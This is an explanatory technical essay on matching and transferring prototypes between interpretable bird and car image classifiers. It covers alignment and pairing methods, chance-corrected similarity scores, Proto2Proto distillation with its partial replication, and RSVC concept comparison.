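Two prototypes can respond to the same region for different reasons. In *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020) altered the hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture of bird pictures and measured how much each prototype's similarity fell. Their ProtoPNet had four white pelican prototypes that look similar to a person, but one depended mainly on shape and contrast, two on hue and one on texture. Another prototype seems to show webbed feet, but it depended mostly on hue, and the best-matching pictures from other species showed red feet. If a second model had a prototype for the webbing, the two prototypes would pick the same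 spot on every bird with red webbed feet, and telling them apart would require birds with only one of those properties.

One model may also use a single prototype for parts that another model represents separately. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) describes a method that splits a bird prototype responding to both the head and the wing into one prototype for each. Splitting ten such mixed prototypes raised their average purity (how consistently a prototype shows one part) from 0.84 to 0.90 without loss of accuracy. Equally accurate models can therefore divide a bird differently, in which case a mixed prototype in one model partly matches two prototypes in the other and fully matches neither.

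Some features in one model have no counterpart in another. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of an early image network from different random starts, and their accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. For each unit in one copy, they found the unit in another whose activity correlated with it most strongly. In the first layer, these correlations ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3.

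More recent evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a larger network's feature vectors as sums of a few learned directions. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compares two autoencoders trained on the same data in the same order from different random initializations. By the paper's criterion, they shared only 42% of their directions. This figure may not carry over to prototype networks, where class labels and projection onto training patches limit what a prototype can become, but it means we cannot assume that every prototype has a counterpart in the other model.

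### Ways to find a counterpart

The simplest method is to match prototypes by list position, so that prototype 12 in one model corresponds to prototype 12 in the other. This is reasonable only if something during training kept the paired prototypes similar, such as a common starting point or a penalty on the distance between them. Proto2Proto uses such a penalty for distillation, and the hospitals in MyThisYourThat average their prototypes by list position.

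Starting two models from the same weights may not be enough to make their prototypes match by number. Maiorca describes experiments by Frankle and colleagues in which two copies of a network continued training from a shared checkpoint, with their data in different orders. The weights of one copy could be changed gradually into those of the other without raising the error only if the copies had first shared enough training. That took 3% of training for a small network on small pictures and 20% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. ProtoPNets that start from the same pretrained backbone still have to learn two new layers and all their prototypes, so the shared backbone does not ensure that prototypes with the same number correspond.

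A second approach fits a map from one latent space to the other. It runs the same pictures through both backbones and pairs the latent patches at the same grid position. If the first model's patches are the rows of a matrix X and the second model's are the matching rows of Y, orthogonal Procrustes analysis finds the rotation or reflection R that makes XR as close as possible to Y. Applying R to the first model's prototypes puts them in the second model's coordinates, where distances between the two models' prototypes are meaningful.

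In ProtoPNet, flipping a coordinate replaces u with 1 − u. This is a reflection combined with a shift, and Procrustes cannot represent the shift. Subtracting each model's average patch from its patches before alignment removes the shift, so a single orthogonal matrix R can represent every swap and flip.

This method assumes that a rotation or reflection relates the two spaces, at least approximately. Maiorca cites work in which such a map aligned the later layers of separately trained image networks as accurately as an unrestricted linear map did. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) describes both kinds of map and pads the shorter vectors with zeros when the lengths differ. The unrestricted map can also stretch the space and mix channels freely. It will usually fit better, but part of the improvement may come from removing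 real differences between the models.

Moschella and colleagues choose a set of shared examples, called anchors, and describe every vector by its cosine similarities to the anchors' vectors in the same model, which avoids fitting a map. This list is the vector's relative representation. Suppose two anchor patches in the toy model have the vectors (0.8, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.7). The prototype (0.9, 0.2) then has the relative representation (0.99, 0.35). Swapping the channels changes the prototype and both anchors together, so the relative representation stays the same and can be compared directly with those from the other model. For a prototype network, each anchor has to be the same place in the same picture, because prototypes correspond to patches.

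The method relies on the angles between feature vectors being the same in both spaces. Flipping both channels of the toy model changes these angles because it shifts the origin. The relative representation becomes (0.99, 0.43), although the model's behaviour is unchanged. Moschella and colleagues note that cosine similarity is not invariant to shifts, and they rely on networks that keep their features roughly centred. A ProtoPNet's features all lie between 0 and 1, so centring matters here too.

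They tested relative representations on two sets of word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec, which other groups had trained on different text. For about 20,000 shared words, the average cosine between a word's two vectors was 0.01. With 300 randomly chosen words as anchors, the average cosine between a word's two relative representations was 0.86. The neighbourhoods agreed less well, as the Jaccard similarity between a word's ten nearest neighbours in the two spaces was only 0.34 or 0.39, depending on the direction of the comparison. Relative representations thus recover the general layout better than the fine detail needed to match ten prototypes of one species.

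Random anchors can also be redundant, and some spaces differ by more than a rotation. In *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on one image network's relative representations and applied it to those of a different type of network. It scored 56.7 out of 100, compared with 81.6 for a classifier trained on the second network's own features. The score rose to 78.6 when they used learned anchors, each a weighted average of several examples, and a similarity measure that corrects for shifts and uneven stretching. This correction suits a classifier that only needs the information to be preserved. In ProtoPNet, however, stretching changes the similarities, so a measure that corrects for it can make two prototypes look more alike than they are.

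The remaining approach compares prototypes by their responses to the same pictures instead of by their vectors, so the two models can have different backbones and vectors of different lengths. An engineer can record how strongly each prototype responds to each picture, or where on the grid its response is highest. *Proto2Proto* (Keswani, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) uses these positions for its Prototype Matching Score because the prototypes of two models lie in different spaces.

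In networks with class-specific prototypes, comparing how strongly prototypes respond can match the wrong ones. A woodpecker's head prototype and its wing prototype both score high on woodpeckers and low on sparrows, so their scores correlate across the whole test set even though they respond to different parts. Restricting the comparison to woodpecker pictures removes most of this effect. Comparing positions separates the head from the wing, provided that both models divide the picture into the same grid, but it doesn't show why a prototype responds there. Applying Nauta and colleagues' alterations to both models can show this.

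Two directions that match as vectors can still affect a network's output differently. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), Karl Li paired the directions of sparse autoencoders trained from different random starts on the same image network. For each pair, he removed one direction's contribution, then separately its partner's, and compared the resulting changes in the image network's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the network, the layer and the number of directions. No pairs passed when he shuffled the partners.

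Two vectors can point the same way but fail to match because they respond to different parts of a picture. Li's formula for the corresponding error at the edited layer is 1 + r² − 2rcρ, where c is the cosine between the two directions, ρ measures whether they are active on the same patches, and r is the ratio of their strengths. The error must not exceed 0.25. If the directions are identical and equally strong, c and r are both 1 and the error is 2 − 2ρ, so the pair passes only if ρ is at least 0.875.

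### Choosing the pairs

Each of these methods except list position produces a table of similarities, and someone still has to choose pairs from it. Here the rows are three prototypes of one model and the columns three prototypes of another:

| | S1 | S2 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | .80 | .75 | .10 |
| T2 | .78 | .20 | .10 |
| T3 | .10 | .15 | .05 |

Greedy pairing takes the highest value first, then the highest value in the remaining rows and columns. It pairs T1 with S1 (.80), which leaves T2 with S2 (.20) and T3 with S3 (.05), an average of .35. The optimal assignment is the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. It pairs T1 with S2 at a slightly lower value (.75) so that T2 can be paired with S1 (.78). T3 stays with S3 (.05), and the average rises to .53.

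Three prototypes per model allow only six pairings, but ten allow 3.6 million, so trying them all becomes impractical. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing by giving each row and each column a number, chosen so that no entry in the table exceeds the sum of its row's and column's numbers. A complete pairing uses each row and column once, so its total cannot exceed the sum of all these numbers. In the example, the row numbers .65, .63 and .05 and the column numbers .15, .10 and 0 meet the condition. They add up to 1.58, which is the total of the pairing above, so no other pairing is better.

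The best pairing still gives T3 a match with a similarity of only .05. The average of .53 doesn't show that two pairs are good and one is bad. Li and colleagues give the example of one network that uses six filters for faces and another that uses five. Five of the six can be matched closely, but the sixth is paired with an almost unrelated filter. Anyone who carries notes from one model to another therefore needs the similarity of each pair as well as the average.

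Matching each prototype to its best partner avoids forced pairs. T1 and T2 would both match S1, and T3 would match S2, for an average of .58. But this average can never be lower than the one-to-one average, and it doesn't show that S3 has no partner. It also depends on which model we start from, since starting from the columns gives .55.

In practice, the two rules often agree. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports a Jaccard similarity of 0.978 between the sets of sparse autoencoder directions matched by each rule. Li and colleagues found that the rules agreed on most units, especially the strongly correlated ones, but that where they differed, the one-to-one match was often much worse.

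One-to-one matching cannot cover every prototype when the models have different numbers of them, as can happen after projection or pruning. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) lets a unit divide its weight among several partners, so a mixed head-and-wing prototype could give half its weight to each of its counterparts. If the models have equal numbers of prototypes, the method reduces to one-to-one matching. *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) describes partial optimal transport, which leaves a chosen amount of weight unmatched. In the example, leaving out one third preserves the two good pairs and leaves T3 and S3 unmatched. The user has to choose how much to leave out, and this affects how similar the models appear.

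### Agreement by chance

When the similarities in the table come from positions, Jaccard similarity is a natural measure. Suppose two prototypes each choose one grid position in each of N pictures, and they choose the same position in a share a of the pictures. Each prototype has a set of N picture-and-position pairs. The two sets have aN members in common and 2N − aN members altogether, so their Jaccard similarity is

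J = aN / (2N − aN) = a / (2 − a).

The score is lower than the share of pictures on which the prototypes agree, except at 0 and 1. Prototypes that agree on half the pictures score 0.33, and those that agree on two thirds score 0.5.

On a 7 by 7 grid, two prototypes with random positions agree on 1 picture in 49, which gives J = 1/97, or about 0.01. Real prototypes have a higher J even when they are unrelated, because Chen and colleagues crop each photograph to the bird, so informative patches tend to lie near the middle of the grid. If both prototypes' positions were random among the nine central ones, they would agree on 1 picture in 9, and J would be about 0.06.

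Searching for the best partner raises the chance score further. Suppose an engineer compares one prototype with 2,000 others on 30 pictures, roughly the number of test pictures per species, and each prototype's position in each picture is random over the whole grid. The best of the 2,000 will almost always agree with the first prototype on at least four pictures, which gives a score of 0.07. With all 5,794 test pictures, the best chance score is typically about 0.014, so using more pictures reduces the effect of the search but not the effect of centred birds.

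Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, studied the same problem in comparisons of whole layers. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest similarity, which favours deep networks because they offer more pairs to search. Gröger and colleagues shuffle the order of the pictures for one network, so that its response to one picture is paired with the other network's response to a different picture, and then repeat the whole search. Doing this many times shows how high the top similarity can be when no real correspondence exists. After this correction, much of the apparent convergence between image and language models disappeared from measures of overall geometry, but agreement about which examples are close neighbours remained.

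*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same correction and applies each shuffle to all layers of a model at once. For prototypes, the equivalent is to apply one shuffle to every prototype of the second model, rebuild the table and run the Hungarian algorithm again. Each prototype keeps its preference for certain positions, so the shuffled scores include agreement that arises because birds are centred in the photos, as well as agreement that arises from searching for the best matches. For class-specific prototypes, shuffling only within each species also preserves differences in how photographers tend to frame different species.

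The p-value is one plus the number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real data, divided by one plus the total number of shuffles. With 999 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 0.001. Given enough pictures, two prototypes with a Jaccard similarity of 0.09 could reach that value, even though they select the same place in only one picture out of six.

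## Copying a teacher's prototypes into a smaller student: Proto2Proto

Matching two finished models can only find a correspondence that already exists. An engineer training a new model can create one by pulling each of its prototypes towards the same-numbered prototype in the old model throughout training. Keswani and colleagues did this for distillation in 2022, in what they believed was the first attempt to transfer prototypes from one network to another. Their method, Proto2Proto, uses a trained prototype network as the teacher and trains a smaller student to copy the teacher's prototypes and some of its latent patches.

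### How closely ordinary students follow their teachers

A student can match its teacher's class scores and still explain them differently, but in practice students often fail to match even the predictions. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured how often a student and its teacher choose the same class. In an easy case, a small teacher learned from 200 handwritten digits, and a student of the same design learned from the teacher's outputs on several hundred thousand characters. The two agreed on more than 99% of test pictures. Agreement was much lower when both were ResNet-56 networks, which are larger, and the task was to sort small photographs into 100 classes, even though the student could in principle have copied the teacher exactly. Some students were more accurate than their teacher, so their predictions must have differed from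 the teacher's.

Stanton and colleagues consider two main reasons why a student may not match its teacher. The pictures used for distillation may not be enough to distinguish a faithful student from an unfaithful one, or training may fail to find a student that matches the teacher even on those pictures. They mostly blame the second, because their students also disagreed with the teacher on the training pictures.

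They also warn that agreement partly results from accuracy. A model that is right on 95% of pictures must agree with one that is right on 75% at least 70% of the time, even if neither has copied the other. As a control, they distill a second student in the same way from an independent teacher. If the first teacher agrees with the second student as often as with its own, the agreement comes from accuracy rather than copying.

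Ordinary distillation can also leave student and teacher with inconsistent explanations of their predictions, as Alharbi, Vu and Thai (2021) found in *Learning Interpretation with Explainable Knowledge Distillation*. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) cites similar evidence that a student language model can keep its teacher's accuracy but lose the teacher's structured reasoning patterns.

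### The patch loss and the prototype loss

Keswani and colleagues first identify the latent patches that are important in the teacher model. For each prototype, they find the nearest latent patch in the image and count it as active if its distance from the prototype is at most a threshold τ. One patch can be the nearest to many prototypes, so 2,000 prototypes may activate only 20 of the 49 patches.

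The first new loss, which the paper calls the Patch-Prototype Correspondence loss, compares the two models' latent patches at the teacher's active positions:

L_patch = average over training pictures of ‖M · (ω_T − ω_S)‖.

Here ω_T and ω_S are the teacher's and student's grids of latent patches for the same image, and M is 1 where the teacher has an active patch and 0 elsewhere. The loss is zero only if the student's vectors match the teacher's wherever M is 1.

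The second, the Global Explanation loss, pulls the prototypes together by list position:

L_prototype = average over i of the distance between the teacher's prototype i and the student's prototype i.

The student's total loss is the usual loss for its design (ProtoPNet or ProtoTree) plus ten times each of these two losses. According to the *Supplementary Material for Proto2Proto*, the training threshold τ was 100. If each of a patch's 256 channels lies between 0 and 1, as in the original ProtoPNet, two vectors can be at most √256 = 16 apart. A threshold of 100 would then exclude nothing, and the student would copy every patch that is nearest to at least one of the teacher's prototypes.

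The teacher and student can have different backbones, but they must have the same grid, vector length and number of prototypes. Layers added on top of each backbone set the vector length, which was 128 for the VGG networks and 256 for the ResNets.

Copying by list position also lets the student use the teacher's decision layer unchanged, because prototype i should play the same role in both models. The student then does not have to learn its own weights for that layer.

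### Three measures of the transfer

Keswani and colleagues measure the result on test pictures in three ways. The average number of active patches (AAP) is calculated for each model separately, and the student's should be close to the teacher's. The average Jaccard similarity (AJS) compares which positions are active in the two models on each picture.

The Prototype Matching Score (PMS) compares individual prototypes. For each prototype, the software records the position of the nearest patch in every test image, however distant that patch is. It then compares these lists for every pair of teacher and student prototypes, finds the optimal assignment, and averages the similarities of the matched pairs.

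The similarity is a modified form of Jaccard. For two sets A and B it is

min(|A ∩ B|, αm) / min(|A ∪ B|, αm),

where |A ∩ B| is the size of their overlap, |A ∪ B| the size of their union and m the size of the larger set. The software computes this for α = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and averages the ten values. The supplement justifies the change with an example: if two prototypes agree on 1,000 of about 10,000 pictures, plain Jaccard is low despite the thousand matches.

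But plain Jaccard is low there because the prototypes disagree on 90% of the pictures, not because there are many pictures. Both sets have N members for N pictures, so the denominator is always αN. If the prototypes agree on a share a of the pictures, the value for each α is the smaller of a/α and 1. For a = 0.4, the first four values are 1 and the others fall from 0.80 to 0.40, so the average is 0.74.

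| Share of pictures with the same position | Plain Jaccard | Modified Jaccard |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (random over 49 positions) | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 11% (random over the nine central ones) | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| 25% | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| 40% | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| 75% | 0.60 | 0.95 |

The modified score is therefore much more generous than it looks. It ranks any two pairs in the same order as plain Jaccard, but a score of 0.74 could mean that prototypes agree on as few as 40% of pictures, which happens if all pairs agree equally often. It would mean 74% only if some pairs always agreed and the rest never did, so the true average must lie between 40% and 74%.

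PMS also has a problem with class-specific prototypes because it counts every test picture, and only about 30 of the 5,794 bird pictures show the prototype's own species. In the other 99.5%, the prototype usually contributes little to the score for the correct species, and its nearest patch may be close to arbitrary. Two prototypes for the same woodpecker species could therefore agree on every picture of that species and still have a low score.

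### Results on birds and cars

This table compares Proto2Proto students with students that have the same backbone but were trained alone, using the ordinary losses of their design. The second and third rows come from the supplement.

| Data and design | Teacher → student | Teacher's accuracy | Student alone: accuracy, PMS | Proto2Proto: accuracy, PMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ProtoPNet | VGG19 → VGG11 | 77.97% | 71.62%, 0.36 | 77.45%, 0.81 |
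| Birds, ProtoPNet | VGG16 → VGG11 | 76.35% | 71.62%, 0.34 | 74.95%, 0.85 |
| Birds, ProtoPNet | VGG19 → VGG16 | 77.97% | 76.35%, 0.39 | 77.33%, 0.88 |
| Birds, ProtoPNet | ResNet50 → ResNet18 | 79.22% | 75.47%, 0.18 | 79.80%, 0.74 |
| Birds, ProtoPNet | ResNet50 → ResNet34 | 79.22% | 78.31%, 0.16 | 79.89%, 0.79 |
| Cars, ProtoPNet | ResNet50 → ResNet18 | 85.31% | 79.96%, 0.14 | 84.00%, 0.72 |
| Cars, ProtoTree | ResNet50 → ResNet18 | 85.70% | 77.87%, 0.12 | 81.50%, 0.65 |

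Both accuracy and PMS rise in every row. For the ResNet18 on birds, PMS rises from 0.18 to 0.74. Average agreement in position was between 6% and 18% of pictures for the student trained alone and between 40% and 74% for the Proto2Proto student. These ranges don't overlap, so agreement improved even on the least favourable reading of the score.

The students trained alone score between 0.12 and 0.39. Prototypes placed at random in the middle of the picture would score 0.31, even before any search for the best match, so scores this low don't show that separately trained models share any prototypes. Accuracy is a poor guide to whether prototypes match. The ResNet34 student trained alone was within a percentage point of its teacher's accuracy but had a PMS of only 0.16.

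Chance also affects the overlap of active patches. On birds, the ResNet50 teacher had 20 active patches on average and the ResNet18 trained alone had 40. Two random sets of those sizes on a grid of 49 would have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.38, and the reported AJS was 0.42. The Proto2Proto student had 19 active patches, so chance would give 0.25, but its AJS was 0.71. Correcting for chance therefore makes the method look better than the raw figures do. Keswani and colleagues chose the test threshold for these figures by grid search, but the supplement's plots show that their student is closer to the teacher across the whole range of thresholds.

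Two of the ResNet students are slightly more accurate than their teacher, so they must differ from it on some pictures. Accuracies of 79.22% and 79.80% are possible with anywhere from 59% to 99% agreement on the predicted species. Keswani and colleagues don't report the agreement, and they don't include Stanton and colleagues' control, a student of a second, independent teacher. That control would show how much of the rise in PMS depends on copying this particular teacher and how much comes from having any good teacher, which may keep the prototypes on the bird.

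In one of two smaller experiments that extend the method, the ProtoPShare procedure merged the prototypes of both ResNet18 students for cars until 960 remained. The Proto2Proto student kept a PMS of 0.70, compared with 0.13 for the other student. Keswani and colleagues present this as a partial answer to the requirement that teacher and student have equal numbers of prototypes, since the student's prototypes can be merged after training. But merging lowered the Proto2Proto student's accuracy from 84.00% to 74.01%.

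The other experiment used ProtoNet, a method for classifying birds from very few examples, in which each prototype is the average of a whole class. With one example per class, copying the teacher raised the student's accuracy from 66.98% to 72.37%, compared with the teacher's 79.09%. A class average doesn't show the user any part of a bird, so this result is evidence only about accuracy.

### Why a copied vector means little by itself

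Keswani and colleagues repeated the training of the ResNet18 on birds with different parts of the method switched on:

| What the student's training includes | AJS | PMS | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet's own losses only | 0.42 | 0.18 | 75.47% |
| ... and the prototype loss | 0.49 | 0.31 | 75.19% |
| ... and the patch loss | 0.54 | 0.61 | 77.63% |
| ... and both | 0.70 | 0.69 | 78.11% |
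| ... and both, with the teacher's decision layer | 0.71 | 0.74 | 79.80% |
| Both losses and the teacher's decision layer, without ProtoPNet's own losses | 0.72 | 0.76 | 79.44% |

Pulling the student's prototypes towards the teacher's raises PMS only to 0.31 when used alone, and it does not improve accuracy. The two-channel model from the previous section illustrates the problem. The teacher's prototype is (0.9, 0.2), and the patch that contains a red crown is (0.8, 0.3), which gives a squared distance of 0.02 and a similarity of 3.9. Suppose the student copies the prototype exactly, but its backbone produces the two channels in the opposite order. The crown's patch is now (0.3, 0.8), so the squared distance rises to 0.72 and the similarity falls to 0.9. The prototype loss is zero, but the copied prototype may now match some other part of the bird better than the crown.

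ProtoPNet's own losses do not correct this. The student's backbone can satisfy the cluster loss by moving the features of any part of the woodpecker, such as the wing instead of the crown, toward the copied vector. PMS probably rises at all with the prototype loss alone because the copied vector determines the species, though not which part of the bird the prototype matches.

The patch loss removes this freedom by penalising the difference between (0.8, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.8). The student must therefore use the teacher's coordinates, so the two latent spaces no longer differ by channel swaps, flips or rotations. With this loss alone, PMS reaches 0.61. Although the loss does not directly constrain the student's prototypes, many end up near the teacher's because they train on the same pictures with the same ProtoPNet losses in nearly the same space.

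Without the prototype loss, the student's prototypes need not end up in the same order as the teacher's. PMS is unaffected by the order, because the Hungarian algorithm re-pairs the prototypes before scoring them. But order matters to someone who wants to apply notes on the teacher's prototypes to the student's prototypes with the same numbers. For them, the prototype loss is more useful than its small effect on PMS suggests, since it is the only one of the two losses that links prototypes by number. Scoring only the pairs with equal numbers would test this. That score can't be higher than PMS, which uses the best pairing, but the paper doesn't report it.

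Accuracy with the teacher's decision layer rises by 1.7 points, which is some indirect evidence that training did not scramble prototypes between species. If it had, the teacher's weights would raise the scores of the wrong classes and accuracy would collapse. But the ten prototypes of one species have similar weights, so a swap between a woodpecker's head and its wing would hardly affect accuracy.

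The last row of the table drops cross-entropy and the rest of ProtoPNet's losses. The remaining training objective uses no species labels, yet the student still classifies 79.44% of the birds correctly. The difference from 79.80% is smaller than the standard error of either figure, which is about half a point. This is good evidence that the copying works as a whole, since a student that reproduces the teacher's patches and prototypes closely enough needs little else to classify well.

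### Comparison with other kinds of distillation

Keswani and colleagues compared their method, using car images, with two established ways of copying a teacher's internal features. Hint training makes the student imitate the teacher's feature map, while relational distillation makes it reproduce relations between examples, such as which pictures lie close together in the teacher's feature space.

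| ResNet18 student on cars | AJS | PMS | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained alone | 0.45 | 0.14 | 79.96% |
| Hint training | 0.48 | 0.15 | 81.52% |
| Relational distillation | 0.53 | 0.27 | 83.31% |
| Proto2Proto | 0.62 | 0.72 | 84.00% |

Relational distillation achieves most of the gain in accuracy but little of the gain in PMS. We would expect this from the symmetries of the latent space, because distances between pictures stay the same when the whole space rotates. A student can therefore reproduce all of those distances and still put every prototype somewhere else. The two students differ by only 0.7 points in accuracy, so an engineer who looked at accuracy alone might reasonably pick either, but the choice matters a great deal to a specialist who has notes on the teacher.

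The result for hint training is harder to explain. Copying a whole feature map should fix the coordinates at least as firmly as copying the active patches, but PMS hardly changes. The original form of hint training copies an intermediate layer. If Keswani and colleagues used it that way, the layers above could still rearrange the channels before they reach the prototypes. The hint student also lacked the prototype loss and the teacher's decision layer. The comparison does not include a student that copied all 49 patches of the final grid, so it cannot show whether selecting the active ones matters.

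### The replication

A student team tried to confirm these findings. Bikker, de Kleuver and colleagues (2023) published the result in July 2023 as *[¬Re] Reproducibility study of 'Proto2Proto'*, in ReScience C, a journal for replications of computational research. The journal marks the titles of failed replications with [¬Re] and failed reproductions with [¬Rp], where ¬ means "not". In a replication, researchers repeat a study with some technical details changed, while in a reproduction they run the same computation on the same data.

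The verdicts are more mixed than the label. In their conference poster, *Reproducibility study of 'Proto2Proto'*, de Kleuver, Bikker and colleagues divide the original paper into four claims:

| Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The student is more faithful to the teacher than a student trained alone, with equal or better accuracy | Weak support |
| The prototype loss brings the student's prototypes close to the teacher's | Not tested |
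| The patch loss makes the student's local representations similar to the teacher's | Results against it |
| The three measures determine how faithful the student is | Support from a theoretical analysis |

For the third verdict, the team describe their results as in line with the original paper, but conclude that they count against the claim. The original ablation is compatible with this conclusion. AJS is supposed to measure the effect of the patch loss, but the patch loss alone raises it to 0.54, only slightly above the 0.49 reached with the prototype loss alone. PMS is supposed to measure the effect of the prototype loss, but the patch loss raises it far more. On these figures, the two losses work mainly in combination, and neither measure isolates the effect of the loss it was designed for.

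The fourth verdict is about the logic of the measures. It doesn't conflict with the difficulties above, because a measure can rise whenever a student becomes more faithful to its teacher and still have a misleading scale.

The replication was small, using 60 hours of GPU time, and the team named the computing demands of the original experiments as a significant constraint. They worked with the original code, which ran but lacked parts needed for some experiments. The original authors did not reply to their request for trained weights and missing settings. The replication code, which Gerson de Kleuver published under the account gersondekleuver, covers the ResNet50 and ResNet18 on cars. Its training folder is named "train_augmented_less", which suggests that the team used fewer altered copies of the training pictures than the original recipe requires.

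This scope was normal for the annual challenge that the study was part of. Most participants were students on machine-learning courses, as Sinha, Bleeker and colleagues (2023) explain in the editorial *ML Reproducibility Challenge 2022*. They did not have to test all of a paper's claims and could reuse its code, and reviewers accepted 45 of 74 reports. According to ReScience C, a failed replication is hard to interpret if nobody has first reproduced the original computation, since the cause could be the method, the code or the data. Overall, Proto2Proto's main result has weak independent support on one dataset, and no one outside the original team has confirmed the size of the effect on birds.

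### Later distillation research

Later researchers addressed parts of the problem, mostly for networks without prototypes. In *Good Teachers Explain*, Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues (2024) train the student to match both the teacher's class scores and its heat map for the predicted class. They propose judging a student's faithfulness by whether it predicts the same classes as the teacher, relies on the same features when the background becomes misleading, and gives explanations that keep properties of the teacher's explanations.

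In the first test, a ResNet-18 learned from a ResNet-34 on ImageNet. With only 50 images per class, adding the heat maps raised agreement with the teacher from 55.5% to 61.7% and accuracy from 49.8% to 54.9%. With the full training set, agreement rose only from 81.2% to 81.6%, and accuracy stayed at 71.8%. A ResNet-18 trained without a teacher agreed with the same ResNet-34 on 76.8% of images, so here too agreement may partly be a by-product of accuracy.

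A heat map for the whole class would not be enough to align prototypes, because different sets of prototypes can add up to the same map. But the second test would suit Proto2Proto well, because a student can match the teacher's positions on ordinary photographs and differ from them when the background changes.

Etcibasi and Cinbis (2026), in *You Don't Need Aligned Representations*, instead use 500 frozen random vectors as prototypes for distillation and compare both networks' features with them. A fixed random map takes the teacher's features into the space of these vectors, and the student learns its own map. For each vector, training rewards correlation between the student's 7 by 7 heat map and the teacher's. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, this raised accuracy by up to 7.98 percentage points over an earlier method for teachers and students with different architectures.

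The random vectors don't correspond to parts of objects, so they can't explain anything to a user. But the method provides complementary evidence for the same point as Keswani and colleagues' ablation, because both networks have identical prototypes from the first step and training only has to bring the student's features into the right relation to them. The two maps also accept features of any length, and Etcibasi and Cinbis argue that it makes little sense to directly compare features that differ in length and kind between architectures.

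The survey *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026) describes distillation work in medical imaging by Wang and colleagues, in which a black-box classifier teaches a prototype-based student and the two then make predictions together. Because the teacher has no prototypes, the student's are new, and a specialist has to inspect them from the beginning.

### Using the teacher's inspection for the student

Suppose the specialist's notes cover all 2,000 prototypes of a ResNet50 teacher, and the engineer has distilled a ResNet18 from it with Proto2Proto. The decision weights are the easiest part to transfer. If the student uses the teacher's decision layer, a background prototype that the specialist disabled by setting its weights to zero stays disabled. But another prototype of the same species may have begun to respond to the background, so the student won't necessarily ignore it.

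The notes on what each prototype responds to are less reliable. PMS is only an average, so it can hide a bad match. The supplement shows one from ProtoTree, where a prototype's number also fixes its place in the decision tree. In one part of the tree, three of the student's prototypes are identical to the teacher's, but a fourth shows a different part of the same car. A note such as "headlight" would be wrong for that prototype, even though its number and source photograph are right.

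The engineer can find many such cases with little effort. She runs both models on the test pictures of each species, and the software counts how often the two prototypes with the same number match the same position. It can also list the photographs from which projection took each pair. The specialist then rechecks the pairs that match different positions and spot-checks the rest.

Even pairs that always choose the same position can respond to different features there. The patch loss gives some protection because it copies the whole vector at each position, and with it the strength of every prototype's response, but it does so only on the training pictures. If webbed feet are always red in those pictures, a student that detects the colour can reproduce the vectors of a teacher that detects the webbing. This is the first of Stanton and colleagues' two causes, distillation pictures that don't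 distinguish a faithful student from an unfaithful one. The difference in architecture adds to the risk, because Carmichael and colleagues found that a latent patch in most backbones depends on the entire picture. A ResNet50 and a ResNet18 may therefore use different surroundings for the same square of the grid. Altering the same photographs for both models, as in the previous section, can reveal such differences.

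Faults found in a teacher's prototypes are more likely to carry over to the student than clean inspection results are. If a teacher's wing prototype responds to compression traces, a student that learns to reproduce its patches on the same compressed photographs will probably respond to them too, so the specialist should check the student for each known fault. Prototypes that passed inspection in the teacher still need to be inspected in the student, because the student has a different backbone and can have faults of its own.

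## Finding shared visual concepts in separately trained networks: RSVC

Proto2Proto aligns a student during training, so it cannot help if both models are already trained, for example when two groups have each built a bird classifier. Notes on one model then apply to the other only if both networks learned the same parts. In the Proto2Proto experiments, the match scores of ordinarily trained students were too low to show that they had learned the same parts as their teacher. But a network's features may contain information about a part even if none of its prototypes represents that part.

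Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, developed RSVC, a method that looks for such information. It works on ordinary image classifiers, which have no prototypes. RSVC extracts visual concepts from each of two networks and tests how well the other network's features can predict them.

### Extracting and comparing concepts

RSVC handles one class at a time. For the class "blue jay", for example, it collects pictures that a network classifies as blue jays, correctly or not, so the concepts also cover its mistakes. It resizes each picture to 224 by 224 pixels, cuts out 16 squares of 64 by 64 pixels, enlarges each square to the network's input size and runs the network on it. This gives one feature vector per square, taken in most experiments from the layer just before the class scores.

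A factorisation algorithm then finds ten vectors, called concepts, whose weighted sums approximate all these feature vectors. The weights, called coefficients, are never negative. Suppose a network has three features and two concepts, (1, 0, 2) and (0, 3, 1). A square with the features (2, 3, 5) is twice the first concept plus once the second, so its coefficients are 2 and 1. To find out what a concept represents, a person looks at the squares with the highest coefficients for that concept.

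To compare two networks, RSVC pools the pictures it collected for both and recalculates the coefficients on this common set. The quick comparison correlates a concept's coefficients with those of every concept in the other network and keeps the highest correlation. It needs little enough computation to run on many layers. In the four pairs of networks that Kondapaneni and colleagues compared, similarity was highest in the early layers, fell with depth and rose slightly towards the final layers.

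The quick comparison, like one-to-one matching of prototypes, underestimates the similarity of two networks that divide an object into concepts differently. For example, one network may have a single concept for a dog's ears and snout, while the other has a separate concept for each.

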